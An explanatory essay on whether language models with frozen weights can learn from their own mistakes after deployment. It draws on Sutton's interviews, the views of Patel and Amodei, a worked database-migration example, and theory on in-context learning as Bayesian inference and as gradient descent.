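# Whether deployed language models learn from their mistakes

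## What it means for a deployed model to learn from being wrong

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and predicts what text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do coding agents, where the model's output can also trigger commands, such as opening a file or running a test. A model's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Most developers freeze the weights before release, so they do not change while the model serves users.

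A frozen model still makes mistakes, and it often receives evidence of them through an error message, a failed test or a complaint from the user. People disagree about whether anything the model does in response counts as learning. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, holds that such a model never learns from the consequences of what it does. Yet coding agents often hit an error and fix it within a minute.

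### Training, freezing and release

The weights start out as random numbers. In the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Later stages use less data and aim at particular behaviour. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of a task done well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the update makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This is called outcome-based reinforcement learning when the score depends on results, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model practises in a training environment, which is a simulated task that can be reset. A model's own failures can therefore shape its weights before release, and the dispute is about what happens afterwards.

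During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. One checkpoint goes through testing and then into deployment, when the model does real work for users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers keep improving their models and may use records of real conversations to do so, a practice known as retraining on deployment data. But the improvements go into a new version, which goes through its own tests, and the version that made the mistakes doesn't change.

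The system around a deployed model can change even when the model itself is frozen. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the weights and configuration behind a given model ID never change, and any update ships under a new ID. But the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content and the sampling step that picks one word from the computed probabilities can all change, and Anthropic warns that behaviour sometimes shifts slightly as a result. For its older models, Anthropic also offers short aliases that point to the latest snapshot, so a program that uses an alias can switch from one set of frozen weights to another without any change to its own code.

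The input changes most. A model computes its answer from its weights and the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. In 2020 the window of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, held 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words). Several models now take a million or more. Anthropic says the window of its coding agent, Claude Code, holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened and the agent's earlier responses. Operators can also add stored notes or give the agent a new tool without changing its weights.

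Developers have practical reasons for freezing a deployed model's weights. One copy can serve everybody, and Anthropic tells customers that a dated snapshot is identical on every platform. If conversations changed the weights, the provider would have to keep separate weights for each user or let one user's session alter the model for all the others. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, raises the concern that malicious users could easily make a shared model racist. Updates can also damage old skills. Inductive Bias' *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that a network stores different skills in overlapping weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite something old, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Testing also depends on fixed weights, because a test result describes one version of the model and is informative only as long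 as users get that version.

### Change without new weights

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, is the standard demonstration that a frozen model can change its behaviour. The researchers put worked examples of a task into the model's input, followed by a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as the test allowed. Its weights were the same throughout. A change in a model's behaviour that comes from text in its current input is called in-context learning.

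Brown and colleagues left open whether "learning" is the right word. They explain in a footnote that their terms are meant to stay neutral on whether the model picks up a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from training. On TriviaQA, recognition seems more likely, because solved questions on other subjects can show what kind of answer is expected but rarely contain the answer to the next question. Other tasks in the paper, such as using a made-up word after a single definition, are harder to explain as recognition. In either case, the examples were correct answers that people had supplied, so the experiment showed that input text can improve performance but did not show what a model does with evidence of its own failure.

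What a model learns in context is lost when the context ends. The usual remedy is external memory, which stores notes or records outside the model and puts them back into its context later. When an assistant recalls a user's name from last month, software has found the name in a database and added it to the input. Transformer compares this arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body.

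Continual learning is the more ambitious goal: a system would acquire knowledge and skills throughout its use while keeping those it already had. Researchers usually take this to mean that the model's weights would keep changing. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting.

### Mitchell's definition and five questions

The definition of learning in a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997) is a neutral starting point. Under this definition, a program learns if its performance on a class of tasks, according to some measure, improves with experience. In Mitchell's example, the task is playing checkers, the measure is the share of games won, and the experience is practice games.

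The definition doesn't mention weights. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Machine learning* gives nearly the same formula and describes learning as a change to the "knowledge base" underlying a program, which could plausibly include a file of notes. Other writers tie learning to the weights. Transformer describes it as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights, and S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), a market research report, describes the apparent learning of deployed systems as "conditioning on the prompt". If learning is by definition a change of weights, then a frozen model cannot learn, and there is no need to test whether it does. That is a legitimate way to use the word, but a customer still wants to know whether the same mistake will happen again.

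Mitchell's definition is too broad in other ways. It includes programs that improve after someone gives them a manual, though they have made no mistake, and programs whose improvement vanishes after ten minutes. It also doesn't specify what counts as the program, which could be the model alone, the model with its notes, or the model together with the company that retrains it. Whether the program learns may depend on which of these is meant.

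Sutton denies that frozen models do a narrower kind of learning, learning from consequences. This means a lasting change in behaviour caused by the observed outcome of the system's own action. Five questions help to decide whether a given case qualifies.

1. Does the signal come from the outcome of the system's own action? An error message after a command does. A model answer written by somebody else does not, however useful it may be. Outcomes are also harder to use than model answers. Montana State University's *Chapter 1*, a set of course notes on machine learning, points out that indirect examples raise the problem of credit assignment: a lost game of checkers does not show which move lost it.
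2. Does later behaviour change because of it? A correct second attempt proves little, since a model's output varies from run to run and might have been right anyway. The proper comparison is with the same system without the experience. The difference in performance is the gain.
3. Does the change outlast the episode, that is, the conversation or task in which the mistake occurred?
4. Does it carry over to new cases? An agent that avoids only the exact command that failed has picked up much less than one that avoids the underlying fault.
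5. Who closes the loop, the agent or its developer, and how long does that take? An agent can turn an outcome into a change within seconds. A company may need months. Sometimes a user does the job, by typing in a correction.

Strictly, the definition requires only that a signal from the system's own action affects its behaviour and that the effect persists to some degree. But a change that never transfers to new situations has little value, and when the developer does all the work of turning errors into improvements, one can reasonably question whether the system or the developer has learned.

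### A failed database migration

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a compulsory "region" field to its table of customers. The agent writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The script works on the empty test database but fails on the live one, because 40,000 existing customers have no region and a compulsory field can't be blank. The safe procedure is to add the field as optional, fill it in for the existing customers, and then make it compulsory. A week later, somebody asks the agent to add a compulsory "currency" field to the table of orders.

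An agent that can learn only from its context does well on the first day. The error message enters the context window, the model accounts for it in the next script, and the migration succeeds a few minutes later. The signal came from the agent's own action, and no human had to step in. But each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's guide to the product, and the failure did not change the weights. In a new session, the agent is therefore as likely as before to write the faulty script, given the same input. The input may differ, though, because the corrected migration is now a file in the company's code. If the agent opens that file before writing the new migration, it has an example to follow, and the repository has served as a memory without anyone having planned it.

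A saved note makes this less a matter of luck. After the failure, the agent could record that a compulsory field on a table with existing rows has to start out as optional. A week later, the software could put the note into the context and the agent could apply it to the orders table. For that to happen, the note has to be saved and then found. In Claude Code, the model judges what is worth saving, and Anthropic says it leaves out debugging fixes because it can work them out again from the code. It may or may not save the general rule about compulsory fields. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index at the start of a session, and the agent opens more detailed notes on demand. The notes also stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent starts without them.

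Users can write the rule down themselves in an instruction file that the software loads at every session, and Anthropic advises them to do so when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. The correction then carries over to later sessions because the user recorded it. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, because the file is only more text in the context. For a rule that must hold every time, it recommends a hook, a command that runs at a fixed point whatever the model does. A hook that tests every migration on a populated copy of the database would catch the faulty script a week later and protect the customers' data, even though the agent had learned nothing.

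Retraining takes longer. The developer would have to obtain a record of the failed session, turn it into training material (perhaps a training environment with a well-filled database), train a new checkpoint, test it and release it. After one week the company is almost certainly still using the old version. Once the new version arrives, the improvement needs no note and reaches every customer, including those who never had a failed migration. If the retraining works, it may also cover cases that a one-line note would miss. How far this counts as learning from consequences depends on the training material, though the developer makes the correction in either case. Training on the failed attempt and its error message would use the outcome of the model's own action, whereas training on correct migrations by human engineers would not, even if the new version behaved the same way.

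Immediate weight updates would come closest to how a human engineer learns from the mistake. A week later, in a fresh session with no notes, the agent would be more likely to write the safe script. But one failure can support more than one lesson, and the update could store the wrong one. The right lesson is to check whether the table already has rows. Making every new field optional would also have prevented the error, but it would lead to a badly designed database next time. The operator must also choose which customers' models change. One compromise is to leave the main weights alone and give each customer an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.

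Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, proposes a design of roughly this kind, in which a small second network converts what a user says into a modification of the shared model and revises it during the session. For this to help with the orders table, the operator would have to keep the modification for a week. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reports an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights received its own graded answers, worked out where it had gone wrong and edited its weights directly, with no training run. One edit raised its accuracy on problems it had never seen by 6.6 percentage points, and its accuracy only rose over eight consecutive sessions. This does well on most of the five questions, since the errors were the model's own, the change stayed in the weights and it carried over to new problems. However, the grades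 came from test problems with known answers, whereas a failed migration in a live database produces an error message and the agent has to work out the correct script.

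## The argument that a model with frozen weights cannot learn

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, made this argument at length in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who took the other side. The two men often use the same word for different things, but Sutton's argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To learn from experience is to do something, see what happens and change as a result.
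2. This requires something that events can prove wrong: a goal, which an action can fail to reach, or a prediction, which can turn out false.
3. A deployed language model has neither. Training taught it what a person would say in a given situation, and nothing in its ordinary work tells it what the right thing to say would have been.
4. When something unexpected happens, the model makes no adjustment.
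5. So a deployed language model does not learn from experience.

If learning requires change and the model doesn't change, that is enough to conclude that it doesn't learn. The part about goals and predictions adds a more serious objection, that the model would have nothing to learn from even if its weights could change.

Patel objected to Sutton's definition of learning. He said that children imitate adults, and that nobody works out how to hunt seals in the Arctic without copying their elders. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Their disagreement matters less here than it does for theories of the mind, because Sutton's definition is close to what learning from consequences means.

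### Whether a deployed model ever finds out that it was wrong

Sutton told Patel that language models have no "ground truth". Patel answered that they do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting a token doesn't influence it. His objection is fair for the first stage of training, but developers now also use outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which an attempt can fail. When Patel brought up models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he distinguished mathematics, which he considered a matter of computation, from the physical world, where he said the consequences of actions have to be learned.

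Deployed models can get feedback showing they were wrong when they write software. The coding agent whose migration failed could not have deduced that 40,000 customers had no region, but when it ran the script, the database rejected it. Sutton had described this kind of feedback a few months earlier. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which he wrote with his former student David Silver (Silver and Sutton, 2025), notes that coding and tool use rely increasingly on execution feedback, where the agent runs its code and observes the result. A chatbot that advises somebody on a dispute with a landlord usually gets no such feedback, because the user closes the window and doesn't report how the dispute ended.

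Sutton said a model doesn't predict how a user will reply. Patel pointed out that one could ask it to. Sutton agreed that it would answer but said the answer wasn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model won't change if the reply turns out differently. By "surprise", then, he means adjustment, so his remark that models are never surprised only restates the premise that they don't adjust.

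Patel's counterexample was a model that identifies its approach to a maths problem as wrong and starts again with another. Sutton didn't respond to it. The counterexample succeeds if "change" has its ordinary sense, as does the example of the agent that writes a different script after an error. If "change" means new weights, Sutton is right, and the remaining question is why only a change in the weights should count.

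### "Their weights never change"

Sutton and another former student, Khurram Javed, addressed this in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The two have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continually. Sequoia is an investment firm, and Sutton mentions that he had talked with the hosts that day about investing. The interview is therefore partly a pitch, though its arguments should still be judged on their merits.

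One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, objected that today's assistants store memories about her and learn in context. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." She asked whether changing a small number of weights would be enough or whether all of them had to change. He gave no number, but pointed to the new concepts that formed during training and said that one would want this process to continue rather than happen once. His test seems to be whether the system can still form new concepts. An adapter that only made a model more polite would fail this test even though some weights had changed. If a model could form a new concept from the text in its context, it would be less clear why the weights had to change at all.

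Javed gave Sequoia Capital a more exact version of the argument. He said new text changes the model's state, but training has already fixed how the model responds to each state. He accepts that some of what a system learns can be stored in its context, as long as the weights can change too. His example is people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but some learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. After twenty years of relying on proprioception, the brain relearns a basic skill without it.

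A written note seems unlikely to do that, but most workplace mistakes are shallower. An agent that fails to check whether a table has rows already has the concepts of tables and rows, so a reminder may be enough.

Sutton has also defined learning more broadly. In a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. They add that the adaptation "may happen by any means", for example by updating the weights or by adapting in context to feedback from the environment. By that definition, an agent that repairs its script after an error message is learning by trial and error. Sutton may have changed his mind, or he may think such learning is too short-lived to matter, but the footnote does not come up in either interview.

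Even if learning requires changing a model's weights, some commercial systems already do it. When the hosts mentioned Tab, the autocomplete model of the coding tool Cursor, Javed agreed that it and Cursor's larger model, Composer, are examples of continual learning. He thinks the method is inefficient because the company pools data from many users and makes one update for everybody. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the model should learn.

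Cursor has a reason to pool the data, since updates from single examples are especially prone to catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the problem is "totally curable". He proposes giving each weight its own step size, which the system would learn, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives. The network would also keep receiving new random units, as in his continual backpropagation algorithm. Javed added that developers couldn't apply this method to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch with these algorithms, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. For large language models, this is still a plan, which Sutton hopes to carry out within a couple of years.

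### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed think that learning must continue after release because of what they call the big world hypothesis. As Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised it for a talk by Javed, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent could not represent the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) even with unlimited data. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and Javed says that two equally complex systems cannot fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and an approximation that works well in one part of the world works poorly in another.

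Sutton applied this to jobs when he spoke to Patel. He argued that people become useful at work by learning things about their own part of the world that nobody could have taught them beforehand, including how their particular clients' tastes differ from the average.

Huang objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that engineers build the simulator, see where it differs from the real world and fix it. The system improves because people learn from its failures on its behalf. A language model improves in the same way when a developer hears about a failed migration and adds a well-filled test database to the training environments. Javed would instead let the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

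The hypothesis is a strong argument that something has to adapt after release, but not that the weights have to. No training run could have included the fact that one company's customer records lack a region, yet a frozen model can discover it by querying the table. Accumulating what it learns is harder, because a year in a job produces far more information than a context window holds, and someone or something has to decide what to keep. An agent that updates its weights faces a version of the same choice, since weights are finite too.

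Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, turned the idea into a theorem. They treat the agent as a finite program that runs inside a larger computer, so that the world is always bigger than the agent. They then give it an unusual objective, interactivity:

*interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)*

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that would produce the agent's future behaviour, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest one that may use its past behaviour as input. The difference is large when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Nobody can compute K in general, so the researchers use prediction errors instead. They take the errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment and subtract the errors of the same predictor when it keeps updating. They prove that if an agent trying to maximise this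 quantity stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

That result depends largely on the objective, because once the predictor stops updating, the two sets of errors are identical and the score is zero. The theorem doesn't establish how a frozen agent would do on goals other than interactivity, such as migrating a company's database. An experiment in the same paper may be more informative. The agent observed only its own actions and had to keep finding new patterns that it could learn to predict. The performance of deep networks with ReLU units, a common kind of nonlinear unit, collapsed on this task. Deep linear networks sustained their performance, and did better with more layers. The test was small and artificial, but because language models are also nonlinear networks, it suggests that letting their weights change would not by itself produce an agent that keeps learning.

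Silver and Sutton reach a similar conclusion by considering the supply of data. They argue that most of the high-quality human text that could still improve a strong model has been used up or soon will be, and that this text doesn't contain new theorems and inventions. Agents therefore need data from their own actions. Today's models mostly work in short episodes and carry little or nothing from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to have a continuous stream of experience instead. For example, a health agent could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on the results.

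They also want rewards to come from consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is guessing at what a person who eats the cake would know. A model that learns from experts' guesses cannot discover a recipe that the experts underrate. This is a good argument for outcome feedback, but a developer could supply much of that feedback before release. Only the argument for streams directly concerns frozen weights. Silver and Sutton think that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation to build on.

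### The saxophone pupil

Patel defends language models against Sutton, but he also complains that they don't improve on the job. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he reported spending more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and was more bothered that they stayed at five. His human editors had become extremely good because they noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked, but he had no way to coach a model to improve like this.

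Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at her first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, and fails, so the teacher adds to the notes. Patel says no one would ever learn the saxophone this way, yet users have no other way to teach a model anything.

Unlike Sutton, Patel doesn't deny that models learn. When he writes an essay with one and replaces its bad paragraphs with his own, he finds that its suggestions become good after about four paragraphs, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. Summaries preserve some of it, but he found them brittle. Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with the model, because the summary had left out why it was made.

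The saxophone is about the worst case for written notes, because so much of the skill is in the lips and fingers, while a rule about compulsory database fields is close to the best case and editing a podcast is somewhere in between. Patel expects summaries to work better in software engineering, where most of what matters is already text. His analogy shows that notes fail for some skills. How much office work depends on such skills is an empirical question, and his evidence is one person's experience with the models of early 2025. He gave even odds that an AI able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a human would exist by 2032.

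In a reply below the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the gap between people and models is one of degree. People learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and he thought reinforcement learning could do much the same. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy product. If so, Patel's problems came as much from a missing feature as from a limit of the technology.

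### Whether context and notes could be enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that models need to learn on the job in Patel's sense. His company sells models with frozen weights, so he too has a stake in the question. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he argued that the existing methods of training and in-context learning may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". In his account, training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning takes the place of on-the-job learning, though it is a little weaker and shorter-term. He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning.

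Amodei's best evidence is code. Engineers have many complaints about Claude Code, he says, but its lack of a year's experience at the company is not high among them. Patel suggested that programming is a special case, because the codebase serves as an external memory that other jobs lack. Amodei replied that this supports his point, because a new engineer might need six months to understand the codebase, while the model reads it into its context. Both can be right, since the method works where people have written down what they know. For Patel's video editor, Amodei imagines a model that studies past edits, watches earlier interviews and asks the staff questions.

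In these examples, however, the model learns from records that other people made. An agent that reads a codebase benefits from the mistakes of the engineers who wrote it, even if it has made none itself. Amodei's argument suggests that a model could do much valuable work without learning from the consequences of its own actions, but it does not settle whether a frozen model can learn from them.

Notes written by the agent would come closer. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens, leaves half of it free for the current task and adds 5,000 tokens of notes a day. The notes would take 100 days to fill the other half. By then the developer may well have released a new model, which could read the old notes and condense them. In principle nothing need be lost, but the agent has to guess which of the day's events a fresh copy will need, and Patel's vanished optimisation shows how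 such a guess can go wrong.

Longer contexts would reduce the need to guess, and Amodei told Patel that achieving them is a matter of engineering rather than research. Patel objected that users see models get worse as the context grows very long. Amodei attributed this partly to training models on shorter contexts than they later handle in use. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

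Patel (2025) gave a further reason for doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies build training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and he argued that this approach would have no future if models were close to learning like humans. Amodei replied two months later that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised badly, and they began to generalise when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same from a broad range of practice tasks. That would explain the spending on these environments, but a model that generalises well from practice still does not retain its interactions from the previous week.

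### No weight change, no learning, no general intelligence

People who cite Sutton often treat three claims as one. The first is that a deployed model's weights stay fixed, which is how most developers run their models and which nobody in these exchanges disputes. The second is that the model therefore learns nothing. This does not follow, because a program can store what it learns outside its weights, and researchers have proved that some networks with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure in their internal activity. The third is that real models do not learn well from their own mistakes in these ways, which only tests can settle.

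The claim that language models cannot lead to general intelligence is a forecast. It could be wrong even if frozen models learned nothing, because developers might unfreeze them or learning on the job might matter less than Sutton thinks. In-context learning could also work very well without making the forecast wrong. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is perhaps a fifth or a quarter of intelligence, but he gave no way to measure the rest.

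The main disagreement about the forecast is whether a model trained on human text is a good place to start. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel borrowed OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which is limited in supply but which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo became superhuman after starting from human games, although its successor AlphaZero, which started from nothing, was better still. Patel also sketched a way for a language model to learn continually, in which it would call its own fine-tuning as a tool and be rewarded when that training helped with later problems. He didn't claim to know whether this would work.

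Sutton had already told Patel that nothing in principle prevents a system from starting with human knowledge and then learning from experience. His objection was that, in his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it, and more scalable methods overtake them. By 2026 the two sides had moved closer. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, and that Oak Lab's algorithms could in principle train a new large language model. Patel concedes to Sutton that current models lack continual learning, need far too much data and depend on a supply of human text that will run out. He still expects language models to reach general intelligence first, and then to build successors of the kind Sutton describes.

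## What theory shows about learning with fixed weights

A network whose weights never change can still learn. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved this for recurrent networks, which feed signals from one step back in at the next. With fixed weights, such a network can approximate the behaviour of a second network while a learning algorithm adjusts the second network's weights. The theorem applied to most of the networks and learning algorithms of the time. As a demonstration, they converted a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust weights, into one with fixed weights.

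A network with fixed weights can learn because a learning algorithm is itself a calculation. It takes a smaller network's current weights, an example and the error on that example, and returns slightly different weights. A larger network can do the same calculation if it carries the smaller network's weights as signals. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) describes how the larger network's weights encode a learning algorithm, while the circulating signals store what it has learned, much like short-term memory. Similarly, when a computer trains a neural network, the chip's wiring stays the same and only the numbers in memory change.

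So Sutton's premise that a frozen model makes no adjustment is true of its weights but not necessarily of the model as a whole. Javed argues more carefully that training has already fixed how the model will respond to each state. That is true of these networks too, yet they still learn. Ordinary training is fixed in the same way, since a programmer decides beforehand how the weights will respond to each error.

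### Learning to play slot machines

Cotter and Conwell's theorem leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce such a network. In 2016 two research groups found that it can. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a game with two slot machines. Each machine paid out with its own probability, which the network wasn't told, and each game lasted 100 pulls. After each pull, the network received its last choice, the reward and the number of the pull. After each game, the researchers cleared the network's internal activity and gave it two machines with new odds. A fixed habit such as always pulling the left lever did no better than chance on average, so training favoured weights that made the network use early results to choose later pulls.

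After 20,000 games, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new ones. It lost less to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known algorithms for this problem, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal benchmark. These figures come from the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what this kind of training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. In a control without the reward among its inputs, the network did no better than chance, so its play improved because of what its earlier choices had earned. This is learning from consequences in every respect except that the improvement lasted only until the end of the game.

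Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, ran a similar experiment with up to 50 machines. With ten machines and 100 pulls, their frozen network earned 83.5 on average, about as much as the Gittins index strategy (82.8) and far more than random play (49.9). With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the strategy's 463.7. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the strategy's choices, and it then did as well as the strategy itself. The network was therefore capable of the better method, but reinforcement learning hadn't produced it.

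### Why training on many tasks produces a Bayesian learner

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain the aim of such training. Their simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. In each round, a program picks a bias at random, tosses the coin ten times and has the network predict each toss from the earlier ones. The network never sees the bias, and its score depends on the probability it gave to each actual result.

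Averaged over all the coins, the best possible score belongs to a Bayesian learner, one that starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. If all biases are equally likely at the start, its forecast is

*P(heads next) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)*

After two heads and a tail, that gives 3/5, or 60%. Nobody programs this formula into the network, but if the network has enough memory to keep the two counts and training finds the best solution, it will behave as if it were using the formula. After training, its forecasts still change with each toss, while its weights stay the same. Ortega and colleagues found that the internal states of a trained network with 20 memory cells formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, in which heads-tails and tails-heads share a position because only the counts matter. Mikulik, Delétang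 and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a range of prediction and slot-machine tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. The trained agents behaved like the ideal ones, and their internal workings were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

Language model training has a similar structure. Each document is in effect a new task, with its own subject and style, and its opening lines are evidence about what will come next. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the theory for in-context learning, on the conditions that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training converges fully. A large language model is unlikely to meet either condition exactly.

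*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that the models it tested do not behave like ideal Bayesians. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's present forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by their chances. This is called the martingale property. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of heads at 60% after two heads and a tail will move to 4/6 if the next toss is heads and 3/6 if it is tails, and 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. The language models' forecasts broke this rule, and their uncertainty did not change with more data as a Bayesian's would. These results count against the ideal version of the theory, but they don't show that the models fail to improve with evidence, since an inconsistent learner can still get better.

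Even an ideal learner of this kind depends on the tasks in its training. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. The formula gives 6/12 after ten tosses and will still be very close to 50% after a thousand, even though the pattern is obvious. The learner was trained only on coins with a fixed bias, so none of its hypotheses allows the order of tosses to matter, and more tosses won't help. A coding agent could get stuck in the same way on a kind of failure unlike anything in its training.

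### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Today's language models are transformers, which use attention instead of circulating signals. Attention lets the model draw on any earlier part of its context. For each position, the layer computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier position. Each key is paired with a value, and the layer adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

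von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one layer of a simplified form, linear attention, can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does. Gradient descent is the procedure behind most neural network training: measure the error, then move each weight a little in the direction that reduces it.

Take a model with a single weight, a slope *w*, which predicts *y* = *w* × *x*. The context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then asks for *y* at *x* = 3. The true slope is 2, so the right answer is 6. Let the slope start at 0 and the step size be 0.1. (The researchers average over the examples, so in their notation this is a learning rate of 0.2 divided by two.) Gradient descent multiplies each example's error by its *x*, adds up the results and moves the slope by 0.1 times the total:

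*new slope = 0 + 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.0*

With a slope of 1.0, the prediction at 3 is 3.0.

The attention layer gets there without computing a slope. The query is 3, the keys are the two *x* values, and the values are the errors, which at a slope of 0 are simply the *y* values:

*prediction = 0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.0*

The answers agree because both calculations use the same products. Gradient descent combines the examples into a slope and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies by 3 before combining the examples.

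A second step requires a second layer. The first layer also subtracts from each example's *y* the part that a slope of 1.0 explains, leaving 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same sum to these remainders: 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5. Adding this to the earlier 3.0 gives 4.5.

| | Slope in gradient descent | What remains of the two *y* values | Prediction at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
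| After one layer | 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| After two layers | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |

Each layer halves the distance to 6. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer would have hit 6 exactly, and with 0.5 it would have overshot to 15. The step size is part of the layer's fixed weights, so training has to set it to a value that suits the tasks the model is likely to face. This is another way learning in context depends on earlier training.

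Training might not produce the weights used in the proof, so von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers from random weights on regression problems with ten examples each. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched those in the proof. On larger inputs than those used in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently by using an improved variant of it.

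Standard transformers use softmax attention, which normalises the weights on the different positions, and this matched gradient descent less closely. One softmax layer with a single set of queries and keys couldn't reproduce gradient descent exactly. A second set brought it closer, but the match was still inexact. The researchers say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression problems.

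### The gap between the proofs and large models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compares the weights in the proof with those of two real language models, LLaMA and GPT-J. The matrices in the proof are mostly zeros, while those in the real models have far fewer values near zero. The real weights also keep changing throughout training, but the proof requires one very specific arrangement. Large models are therefore unlikely to contain the exact construction, though they could do something similar by other means. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) tries to connect the gradient-descent account with the Bayesian one, but its theory leaves out softmax attention. *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review from August 2026, reports that researchers have not settled why in-context learning works, even for the simple types of functions where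 they report success.

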